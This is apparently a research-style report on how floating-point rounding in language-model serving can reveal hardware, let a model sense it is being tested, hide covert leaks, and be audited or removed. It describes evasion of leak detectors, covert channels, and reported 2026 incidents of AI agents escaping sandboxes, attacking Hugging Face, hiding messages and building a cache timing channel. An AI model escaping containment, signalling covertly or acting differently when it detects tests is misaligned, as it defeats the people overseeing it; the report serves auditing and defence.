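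As the textual clues fade, a numerical clue would account for more of a model's remaining suspicion that it is being tested, but the clue would be no stronger. Williams and colleagues warn that "small, subtle mismatches" between test and production can produce evaluation awareness. Still, the remaining suspicion may be small. In the invented example, if the text gives no hint, the GPU raises the probability of a test only to 1.8 percent. Even if the text multiplied the odds of a test by 2.6, the two clues together would raise the probability only to 4.5 percent. A numerical clue would be decisive only if it came from a setup that production almost never uses.

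The OpenAI results also provide some evidence against a strong effect in GPT-5.2. Two of the three measures came from the reasoning of the model doing the work, so they could in principle have reflected a numerical clue. Both stayed close to production levels, even though the simulations used a different sampling pipeline. This evidence is limited because the pipelines may have been numerically identical and because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

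The work needed to make tests realistic may also remove the numerical clue. OpenAI corrected its sampling pipeline to make its forecasts more accurate, and when a test runs on the production pipeline, there is no difference in rounding for a model to detect. The clue would last longest where an evaluator has realistic prompts but can't use the production system, as might happen when an outside organization tests a model on its own machines.

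## What does this mean for containing and auditing AI systems?

Rounding matters more for auditing AI systems than for containing them. It limits how precisely an inspector can check what a data centre has computed. By contrast, the models that escaped their test environments in 2026 used ordinary security holes.

### Leaks that nobody planned for

The problem of containing a program is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. The program might save the data in a file that the owner can read later, or encode it in the bill, which the owner has to see. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read the data from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because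 nobody intended the machine's speed to carry information. He noted that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect on speed would be enough to send a message, though sending it might take a very long time. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every such channel in even a moderately complex system.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed "masking" instead, in which the customer determines everything that goes into a channel. For example, if the bill follows from a published price list, the program can't hide information in the bill. Masking covert channels can require a lot of resources, so he mentioned accepting some leakage and limiting its rate as a less demanding alternative.

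Lampson was concerned only with information going out, but someone testing an AI model also has to consider information coming in, because the model might learn from its own activations what it is running on. This information is limited and doesn't grow. The 23 platforms compared in *FloatDoor* fell into 21 distinguishable groups, so a model that recognised every group perfectly would learn at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. These bits matter only if the platform indicates something important, such as that the model is being tested.

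If an auditor has to tolerate some variation in a model's outputs because of rounding, that variation can hide a message. Information sent out this way can accumulate with every answer. Published work on this threat mostly assumes that an attacker has taken over the server running the model and wants to smuggle out its weights.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

The main defence is inference verification, in which a second, trusted machine recomputes a sample of the answers. A chatbot chooses tokens using random numbers from a generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the provider records the seed, the trusted machine can use the same random numbers when it recomputes an answer.

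*DiFR* describes the procedure. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer to its own copy of the model, which computes the logits for every position in parallel. This is much faster than writing the answer again. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to regenerate a random number gᵢ for every token i and computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The provider should have returned the token with the highest z. (The random numbers follow a distribution that makes this equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities.) If the provider returned a different token, the verifier records the difference between the two z values. Rounding can easily explain a tiny difference but not a large one. The verifier then averages over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has measured on honest machines.

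In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing only the KV cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

A second version of the method compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but the provider has to record and send extra data. The amount depends heavily on whether the provider and the verifier use the same chip. Detecting the 8-bit cache almost perfectly in the largest model took 0.375 bytes per token when both used H200s, and 30 bytes per token, or 80 times as much, when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200.

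The verifier also has to decide which differences are harmless. Tolerating larger differences reduces false alarms but lets more faults go unnoticed. For the largest model, one honest setup with different inference software deviated about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so the standard baseline excluded it. Even without that setup, the baseline covered several GPU setups, and the standard score couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

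### How much could still leak?

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this kind of check into a limit on leakage. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position t. Whatever code an attacker uses, an answer that passes can carry at most

Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits.

A position with only one acceptable token carries no information, and a position with two carries at most one bit. In the experiments, rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, the limit would average about 0.02 bits per token. By comparison, a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could carry 17 bits.

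The measured limit is looser than in this simple example. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take an estimated 200-plus days instead of one. In a test of thousands of requests with fixed seeds, answers from OpenAI's commercial service diverged at only a few positions, so near-repeatability is not confined to small open models.

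These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker can't control the verifier, alter the logs, predict which answers the verifier will check, or leak data another way, such as through timing. Rinberg and colleagues also stress that the check detects leaks but doesn't prevent them.

They left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers, which is difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest traffic from four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 percent of whole answers contained at least one mismatch. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous went off in at least 98 percent of honest runs of 250 answers.

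Their own method keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. It rises when large mismatches are more common than in honest traffic, and falls otherwise. On an honest server, its expected value never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200, or 0.5 percent. The method allows another 0.5 percent for calibration errors, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

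In simulations, this method caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Attackers who knew the seed and leaked information slowly often went undetected for all 250 answers, especially with the two mixture-of-experts models, which produced more mismatches even without an attack. The guarantee holds only while the model, the serving setup and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration, so a provider that updates its software may have to calibrate again.

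A low leakage rate protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 0.02 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take 400 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take only 6,400. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the slow leaks they missed may be too slow to steal weights but could still carry small secrets.

Recomputation can show that a server ran the model faithfully, but not why the model wrote what it did. This is a more basic gap for anyone worried about the model itself. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If a model chose its words to carry a message, an honest server and the verifier's copy would both compute exactly those words, so their outputs would match.

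### From a close match to an exact one

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes removing the tolerance. His proposal is for rival countries that agree to restrain AI development and inspect each other's data centres. An operator who had altered the software or run unreported work could blame any discrepancy on hardware noise, but an inspector who could predict every bit could reject that excuse. In Lampson's terms, statistical checks limit the rate of a leak, while exact recomputation is closer to masking, because the recorded inputs determine every number the server should produce.

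The simplest way to reproduce the bits is to use identical hardware, but an inspector may not have it or trust it, so Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors. It copies how each GPU's tensor cores line up numbers and cut off digits before adding. NVIDIA's chips only approximate the exponential function, so he recorded the chip's result for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. He also catalogued which kernel NVIDIA's closed library selects for each matrix shape, because the kernel determines the order of addition.

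He tested the emulator on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator matched every value he checked in the feed-forward blocks, which account for much of the model's arithmetic, on four types of GPU: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. He also validated a run through all 36 layers. These results and the bit-for-bit match he got for an attention block are very strong evidence that rounding on these chips follows rules that someone else can reproduce.

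For an inspector to repeat a computation, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format the service uses;
- how the operator divided the work across chips, separately for prefill and decode;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step, and the lengths of the requests if the engine mixes prefill with decode.

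Most of these rarely change, and the batch size adds only one whole number per step. The operator can store a cryptographic hash of one set of activations near the end of the computation instead of storing all the activations. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if any bit of the data did. The inspector recomputes the activations and compares their hash with the stored one.

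Checking everything would be far too slow, so the inspector takes a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the size of the data centre. If one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Sampling therefore works against large-scale cheating but not against a rare, small leak.

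Cankaya estimates that this would take between 3 and about 275 server processors running continuously, depending on the number and length of the samples. He estimates that emulation overhead multiplies this by at least ten, so the realistic range is roughly 30 to 2,750 processors. A government inspecting large data centres could afford that.

### What stands in the way

The emulator is still far from covering a real frontier service. It handles only NVIDIA chips and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Cankaya says most frontier models are of this type, and he expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. For short prompts on the H100's generation of chips, NVIDIA's library sometimes selects proprietary kernels that he can't yet emulate. Atomic adds in some training kernels would prevent exact recomputation, although deterministic alternatives exist. Getting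 the exact weights, which the inspector needs, may be an even greater obstacle because a company or government may be unwilling to hand them over.

Cankaya argues that rounding could also reveal unreported requests in a batch. His measurements weaken this argument, because different batch sizes sometimes gave identical numbers. Work that an operator ran separately would leave no trace in the recorded answers, so an inspector would need another way to account for the chips' time.

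Other methods have different weaknesses. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an auditing scheme in which clients recompute selected blocks of a computation and accept results within a floating-point tolerance. The scheme runs on standard hardware and software, but it keeps the tolerance that Cankaya wants to remove. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but one system cited in *DiFR* takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

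A third option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can provide evidence of which code it is running. NVIDIA's H100 has one, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a service that runs models this way, though providers could adapt existing technology within two to three years if regulators required it.

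### One fingerprint, several readers

An inspector can confirm a serving setup from the numbers it produces only if those numbers depend on the setup. The same dependence helps customers identify a provider's hardware and could in principle let a model infer where it is running, so exact auditing conflicts with keeping the setup hidden.

Batch-invariant kernels would stop rounding from revealing how busy a server is, but Cankaya points out that they would also prevent an inspector from using the outputs to check the batch size. He suggests that an operator could choose, or an agreement could require, kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the inspector needs to verify, which would deliberately preserve a side channel.

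The conflict is easier to manage with customers than with models, because an operator can give the hash to the inspector alone and let customers see only the text and any log probabilities the service returns. The operator can't withhold the activations from the model, because the model computes with them. But running tests on production machines would prevent the fingerprint from revealing to the model that it is being tested, and the inspector could still use it.

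### How models got out in 2026

The containment failures reported in 2026 had much simpler causes. In July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown bug to leave a test environment while looking for answers to a cybersecurity exam (Outlook Business, *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*). *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds helped attack the company Hugging Face. The agents had also been leaving each other messages unnoticed for months (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*).

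OpenAI then strengthened its controls, but on September 20 another agent got past them while working on a search task without permission to use the internet. Kahn explains that the agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions. In the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the models already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out.

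The closest case to a numerical channel comes from a deliberate test. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents with no network or shared files communicated through the timing of a processor's cache. Their channel used timing rather than rounding, and it closely resembles the covert channel that Lampson described 53 years earlier.

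None of these accounts mentions a numerical effect. Rounding could still have played a part, since a model that read something from its own activations would leave no trace of it in a network log. But the bugs and open connections are enough to explain how the agents got out. Inference verification probably wouldn't have raised an alarm in any of the real incidents, because nothing suggests that the servers were running the models incorrectly.

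## Can the signal be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can stop server load from affecting a request's rounding, and by late 2026 the best published system did so with about 10 percent more delay. Getting identical results from different chips is harder, and the closest attempt matches most, but not all, of the arithmetic on three NVIDIA GPUs. A developer who only wants to keep a model from recognising tests can more simply run them on the same serving setups as customers' requests.

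| Remedy | Batch size | Number format | Chip and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| 32-bit arithmetic on 16-bit weights | Hidden in nearly all text, but not in every exact number | Visible | Hidden in nearly all text, but not in the exact numbers |
| The same order of addition on every chip | Hidden for batches of up to 64 | Visible | Partly hidden |
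| Tests on production setups | Visible, but no sign of a test | Visible, but no sign of a test | Visible, but no sign of a test |

Adding noise to the outputs hinders outside observers, and further training disables many hardware backdoors, but neither makes two setups compute the same numbers.

### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the three operations in which the order can change.

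The first is normalisation, which sums the squares of each token's activations in order to rescale them. A GPU can give each token to one core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. When there are few tokens, this leaves most cores idle, so fast kernels split each sum among several cores. The batch-invariant version never splits the sum, even when that leaves cores idle.

Ordinary matrix multiplication libraries choose the tile size, the tensor-core instruction and the number of splits to suit the batch size. Thinking Machines compiled a single configuration and used it for every batch size. It ran about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library, and the slowdown was greater for very small batches.

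Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. In a long conversation, a single core would take too long to compute such a sum, so the kernel has to split it into parts. Ordinary kernels use however many parts will keep the GPU busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of each part. If that size is 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

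The engine must also cut long prompts in consistent places. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. By default, the engine takes all of the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so the cut in one user's prompt depends on the length of another's. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the part size, 2,048 tokens in this example.

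### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines and LMSYS made the first measurements in 2025. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang on larger models and proposed a faster method.

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' first version, in vLLM | 1,000 short answers, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 55 seconds, against 26 by default |
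| The same with a better attention kernel | Same | 42 seconds, against 26 by default |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 256 requests, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 24–55% more time, depending on the attention software and text length |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Varying traffic, 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.6–6.3 times the default delay per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Same | 2.8–10.3 times the default delay per token |
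| Detent | Same | 1.01–1.22 times the default delay per token |

The 2026 figures don't mean that the built-in modes got slower. The 2025 tests timed a fixed amount of work, whereas most of the later ones measured servers with requests arriving continuously. A slower engine falls behind on such a server and requests have to wait, and the worst figures come from servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues reduced the traffic to what each engine could handle, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent in the two cases they describe.

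Detent is faster because it keeps the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues observed that many of these kernels are batch invariant by themselves, and that the batch affects the numbers only through the engine's choice of kernel and settings. Detent therefore fixes the few values that this choice depends on. Six were enough for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and nine for a mixture-of-experts Qwen model. In 26 tests that compared log probabilities bit for bit, Detent and the built-in modes passed every time, while standard SGLang failed nine with the Llama model and five with the Qwen model.

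The best settings depend on the traffic. On one workload, settings tuned for a different kind of traffic made the Qwen model take 4.17 times as long per token. The settings can also change the rounding, because some split the attention sum and others don't. Two servers running Detent with the same model and chips could therefore give different numbers if the operator had tuned one for test traffic and the other for customer traffic.

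*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's account of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the system with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure. To limit the slowdown in attention, the developers wrote one kernel that processes a whole sequence on one core and another that spreads a sequence over several cores when there isn't enough work to fill the GPU. The second adds in the same order as the first. They also gave up split-K in most matrix multiplications and report that other optimisations matched or exceeded its speed in most major cases. This is good evidence that batch invariance is practical for a very large model, though other developers would have to do similar engineering for their own systems.

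To avoid slowing down every request, Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and checks only the requests that need reproducible answers. It repeats their computation in batches of a fixed shape and discards any tokens that differ. When Xin and colleagues adapted this system to a newer version of SGLang, its median response time was 15 to 20 percent longer than Detent's even when only 2 percent of requests were marked as needing reproducible answers. When all requests needed them, the response time was about four to five times Detent's. But Gond and colleagues' system was slightly faster than Detent at processing long documents offline when at most 20 percent of requests needed reproducible answers.

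### What batch invariance leaves visible

Batch-invariant kernels hide how busy a server is, but not its chip or software. Thinking Machines notes that the numbers may change with a different GPU or version of PyTorch, so an H100 and an A100 could each give the same result at every batch size, but the two results could still differ.

Other requests can also still affect the output, for example through the shared rounding grids in some 8-bit formats. Xin and colleagues also found that SGLang's deterministic mode can fail to keep answers the same when it samples at random with a fixed seed. The answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

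Using a deterministic mode only for tests could create a new clue. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, so an evaluator might well turn it on while the production servers run without it. Tests and ordinary requests would then use different kernels on identical chips.

### Computing in 32 bits

Yuan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, LayerCast, which makes rounding errors much smaller instead of fixing the order of addition. It stores the weights of a model's main matrix multiplications in bf16, converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication, and does all the arithmetic in fp32.

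The LayerCast tests used one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, two or four A100s, and three batch sizes. With LayerCast, the model scored 43.3 percent on the 30-problem AIME'24 test in all six configurations, while its score in ordinary bf16 ranged from 36.7 to 53.3 percent. Fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged under LayerCast. LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full fp32, which needs about twice as much as bf16, so LayerCast needs roughly a third more than bf16.

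LayerCast saves much less time than memory. When a model generates one token at a time, the GPU must read all the weights at every step, and this reading usually limits the speed. Cooper and colleagues explain that LayerCast writes a temporary fp32 copy of each weight matrix, so the multiplication still has to read 32 bits per weight. Yuan and colleagues put full fp32 at about twice the time of bf16.

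Cooper and colleagues also tested LayerCast by giving three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters the same problems on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary bf16, between 31 and 100 percent of the answers differed on at least one pair of chips, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, at most 0.51 percent differed.

Their measurements explain why greater precision helps so much but never removes the problem completely. For small values of x, the share of tokens whose top two candidates are less than x apart in logits is about ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. If a change of chip shifts the gap by s, it changes the token with a probability of roughly

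ρs / 2,

because only half of the shifts go in the direction that closes the gap. The median shift was 0.063 in bf16 and 0.000018 between an A100 and an L40S with LayerCast. If ρ is 0.1, that gives about 0.3 percent per token in bf16 and about one in a million with LayerCast. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance of a difference falls from about 96 percent to 0.1 percent. A tenfold gain in precision gives ten times fewer changed tokens, but there is no precision at which changes stop entirely.

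LayerCast makes the numerical differences between chips smaller and hides the chip from almost anyone who sees only the text. Someone who can see the exact logits can still tell the chips apart. With LayerCast, the logit gap was bit-identical at only 4.0 percent of positions between an A100 and an L40S, and at 2.3 percent in comparisons with an H100.

LayerCast also doesn't hide the number format. A service that switched from bf16 to LayerCast would give noticeably different answers. If the weights have been quantized, more precise arithmetic can't restore the lost digits. Du and colleagues tried to bring the outputs of different formats closer together without retraining the model. Their adjustment added less than 4 percent to response times on one type of GPU with batches of up to four, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers.

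### Making different chips agree

Cooper and colleagues went further with ReproFuse, which uses the same 16-bit weights and 32-bit arithmetic as LayerCast but fixes the order of addition according to the size of the matrices, regardless of the chip. It also does this arithmetic on the scalar units instead of tensor cores, which is why its multiplications gave identical bits on all three chips.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it converts the weights inside the multiplication and never has to read a 32-bit copy. But without tensor cores the H100 loses its main advantage, and most layers ran more slowly on it than on the L40S.

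ReproFuse doesn't cover attention, normalisation or sampling, but across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, only one response still differed between chips. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the first attention layer, where the H100's result differed from those of the other two chips by about 0.00000006. Much later in the computation, this changed one of 381,426 tokens, but not the final answer to the problem.

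The exact logits differ more often than the text. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4 percent of positions, but it matched the H100's at only 9.6 percent. An observer with exact logits could therefore still recognise the H100. A fixed-order attention kernel would probably remove most of the remaining difference. The method is untested across makes of chip, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

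### Running tests on the production setup

Running tests on production machines keeps the rounding differences but stops them from revealing that a model is being tested. Production can still use several types of chip if each type handles the same share of tests as it does of customers' requests. The tests would also need to share batches with customers' requests, because a server that runs only tests has a different range of batch sizes from one in production.

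Anthropic's account of its faults in August and September 2025 shows how difficult this is for a large service. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, the company offers Claude through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Willison quotes the company as saying that "Each hardware platform has different characteristics and requires specific optimizations". InfoQ adds that Anthropic wants users to get the same quality on every platform, so it must check any infrastructure change on all platforms and configurations.

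Two of the three faults arose on the TPU servers, so tests on NVIDIA GPUs alone would have missed them. Willison notes that Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. According to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026), the company was still using Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs side by side in June 2026.

Keeping a model's quality the same is also a looser standard than keeping its numerical results the same. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. That can be true even if load changes the rounding in every request, since rounding rarely makes answers worse on average.

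Some tests can't use the production service, because an unreleased model has no customer traffic to share a batch with, and tests of dangerous abilities need isolation. But a developer can cut off a test's internet access and still use the same chips, engine and number format as in production.

The prompts have to match as well as the hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model's standard prompt includes the current date. When they ran tests over two days, the change of date alone made as many as 37.6 percent of answers appear to depend on the GPU.

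### Why developers want matching numbers for training

Rounding differences also affect reinforcement learning, which gives developers a reason to remove them besides hiding information. One engine usually generates a model's attempts at a task, and another recomputes the token probabilities and updates the weights. The update rule assumes that both engines give the same probabilities. If they round differently, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts.

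A common correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = probability in the training engine / probability in the generation engine.

When the engines agree exactly, w is 1 and the correction does nothing. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, and its reward collapsed partway through when the engines differed and no correction was used. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it when the two engines gave identical bits.

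Xin and colleagues found a similar collapse in a smaller DeepSeek model, using a training recipe already known to be unstable in bf16. With standard engines, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the score on AIME'24 fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. With matching engines, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843, but the time per token rose by 18 percent.

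These experiments show that rounding differences can ruin a training run, but they don't show that every run needs identical engines. The correction also worked for Thinking Machines, and Xin and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the mismatch by switching from bf16 to fp16.

DeepSeek-V4's developers aim for identical bits in pre-training, later training and inference. They also replaced the atomic adds in parts of the training code with fixed-order sums, which helps them trace the causes of sudden training failures. This would make it easier for an inspector to recompute a training run. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that rounding can distinguish training from deployment, but it would no longer do so if the company also served the model on the same chips with the same kernels.

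### How widely developers use these remedies

In late 2026, the main open inference engines offered batch invariance but did not enable it by default. In vLLM, the feature is under active development and may reduce performance, according to its documentation. The vLLM developers have validated it on models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral families. The documentation also lists a version for Huawei's Ascend chips as tested on four Qwen3 models. SGLang users have been able to turn on its deterministic mode with a single option since 2025.

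DeepSeek is the clearest example of a large developer building batch invariance into its own system. LayerCast is available as an add-on for vLLM, while Detent and ReproFuse are research systems published in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have disclosed whether their commercial services use batch-invariant kernels.
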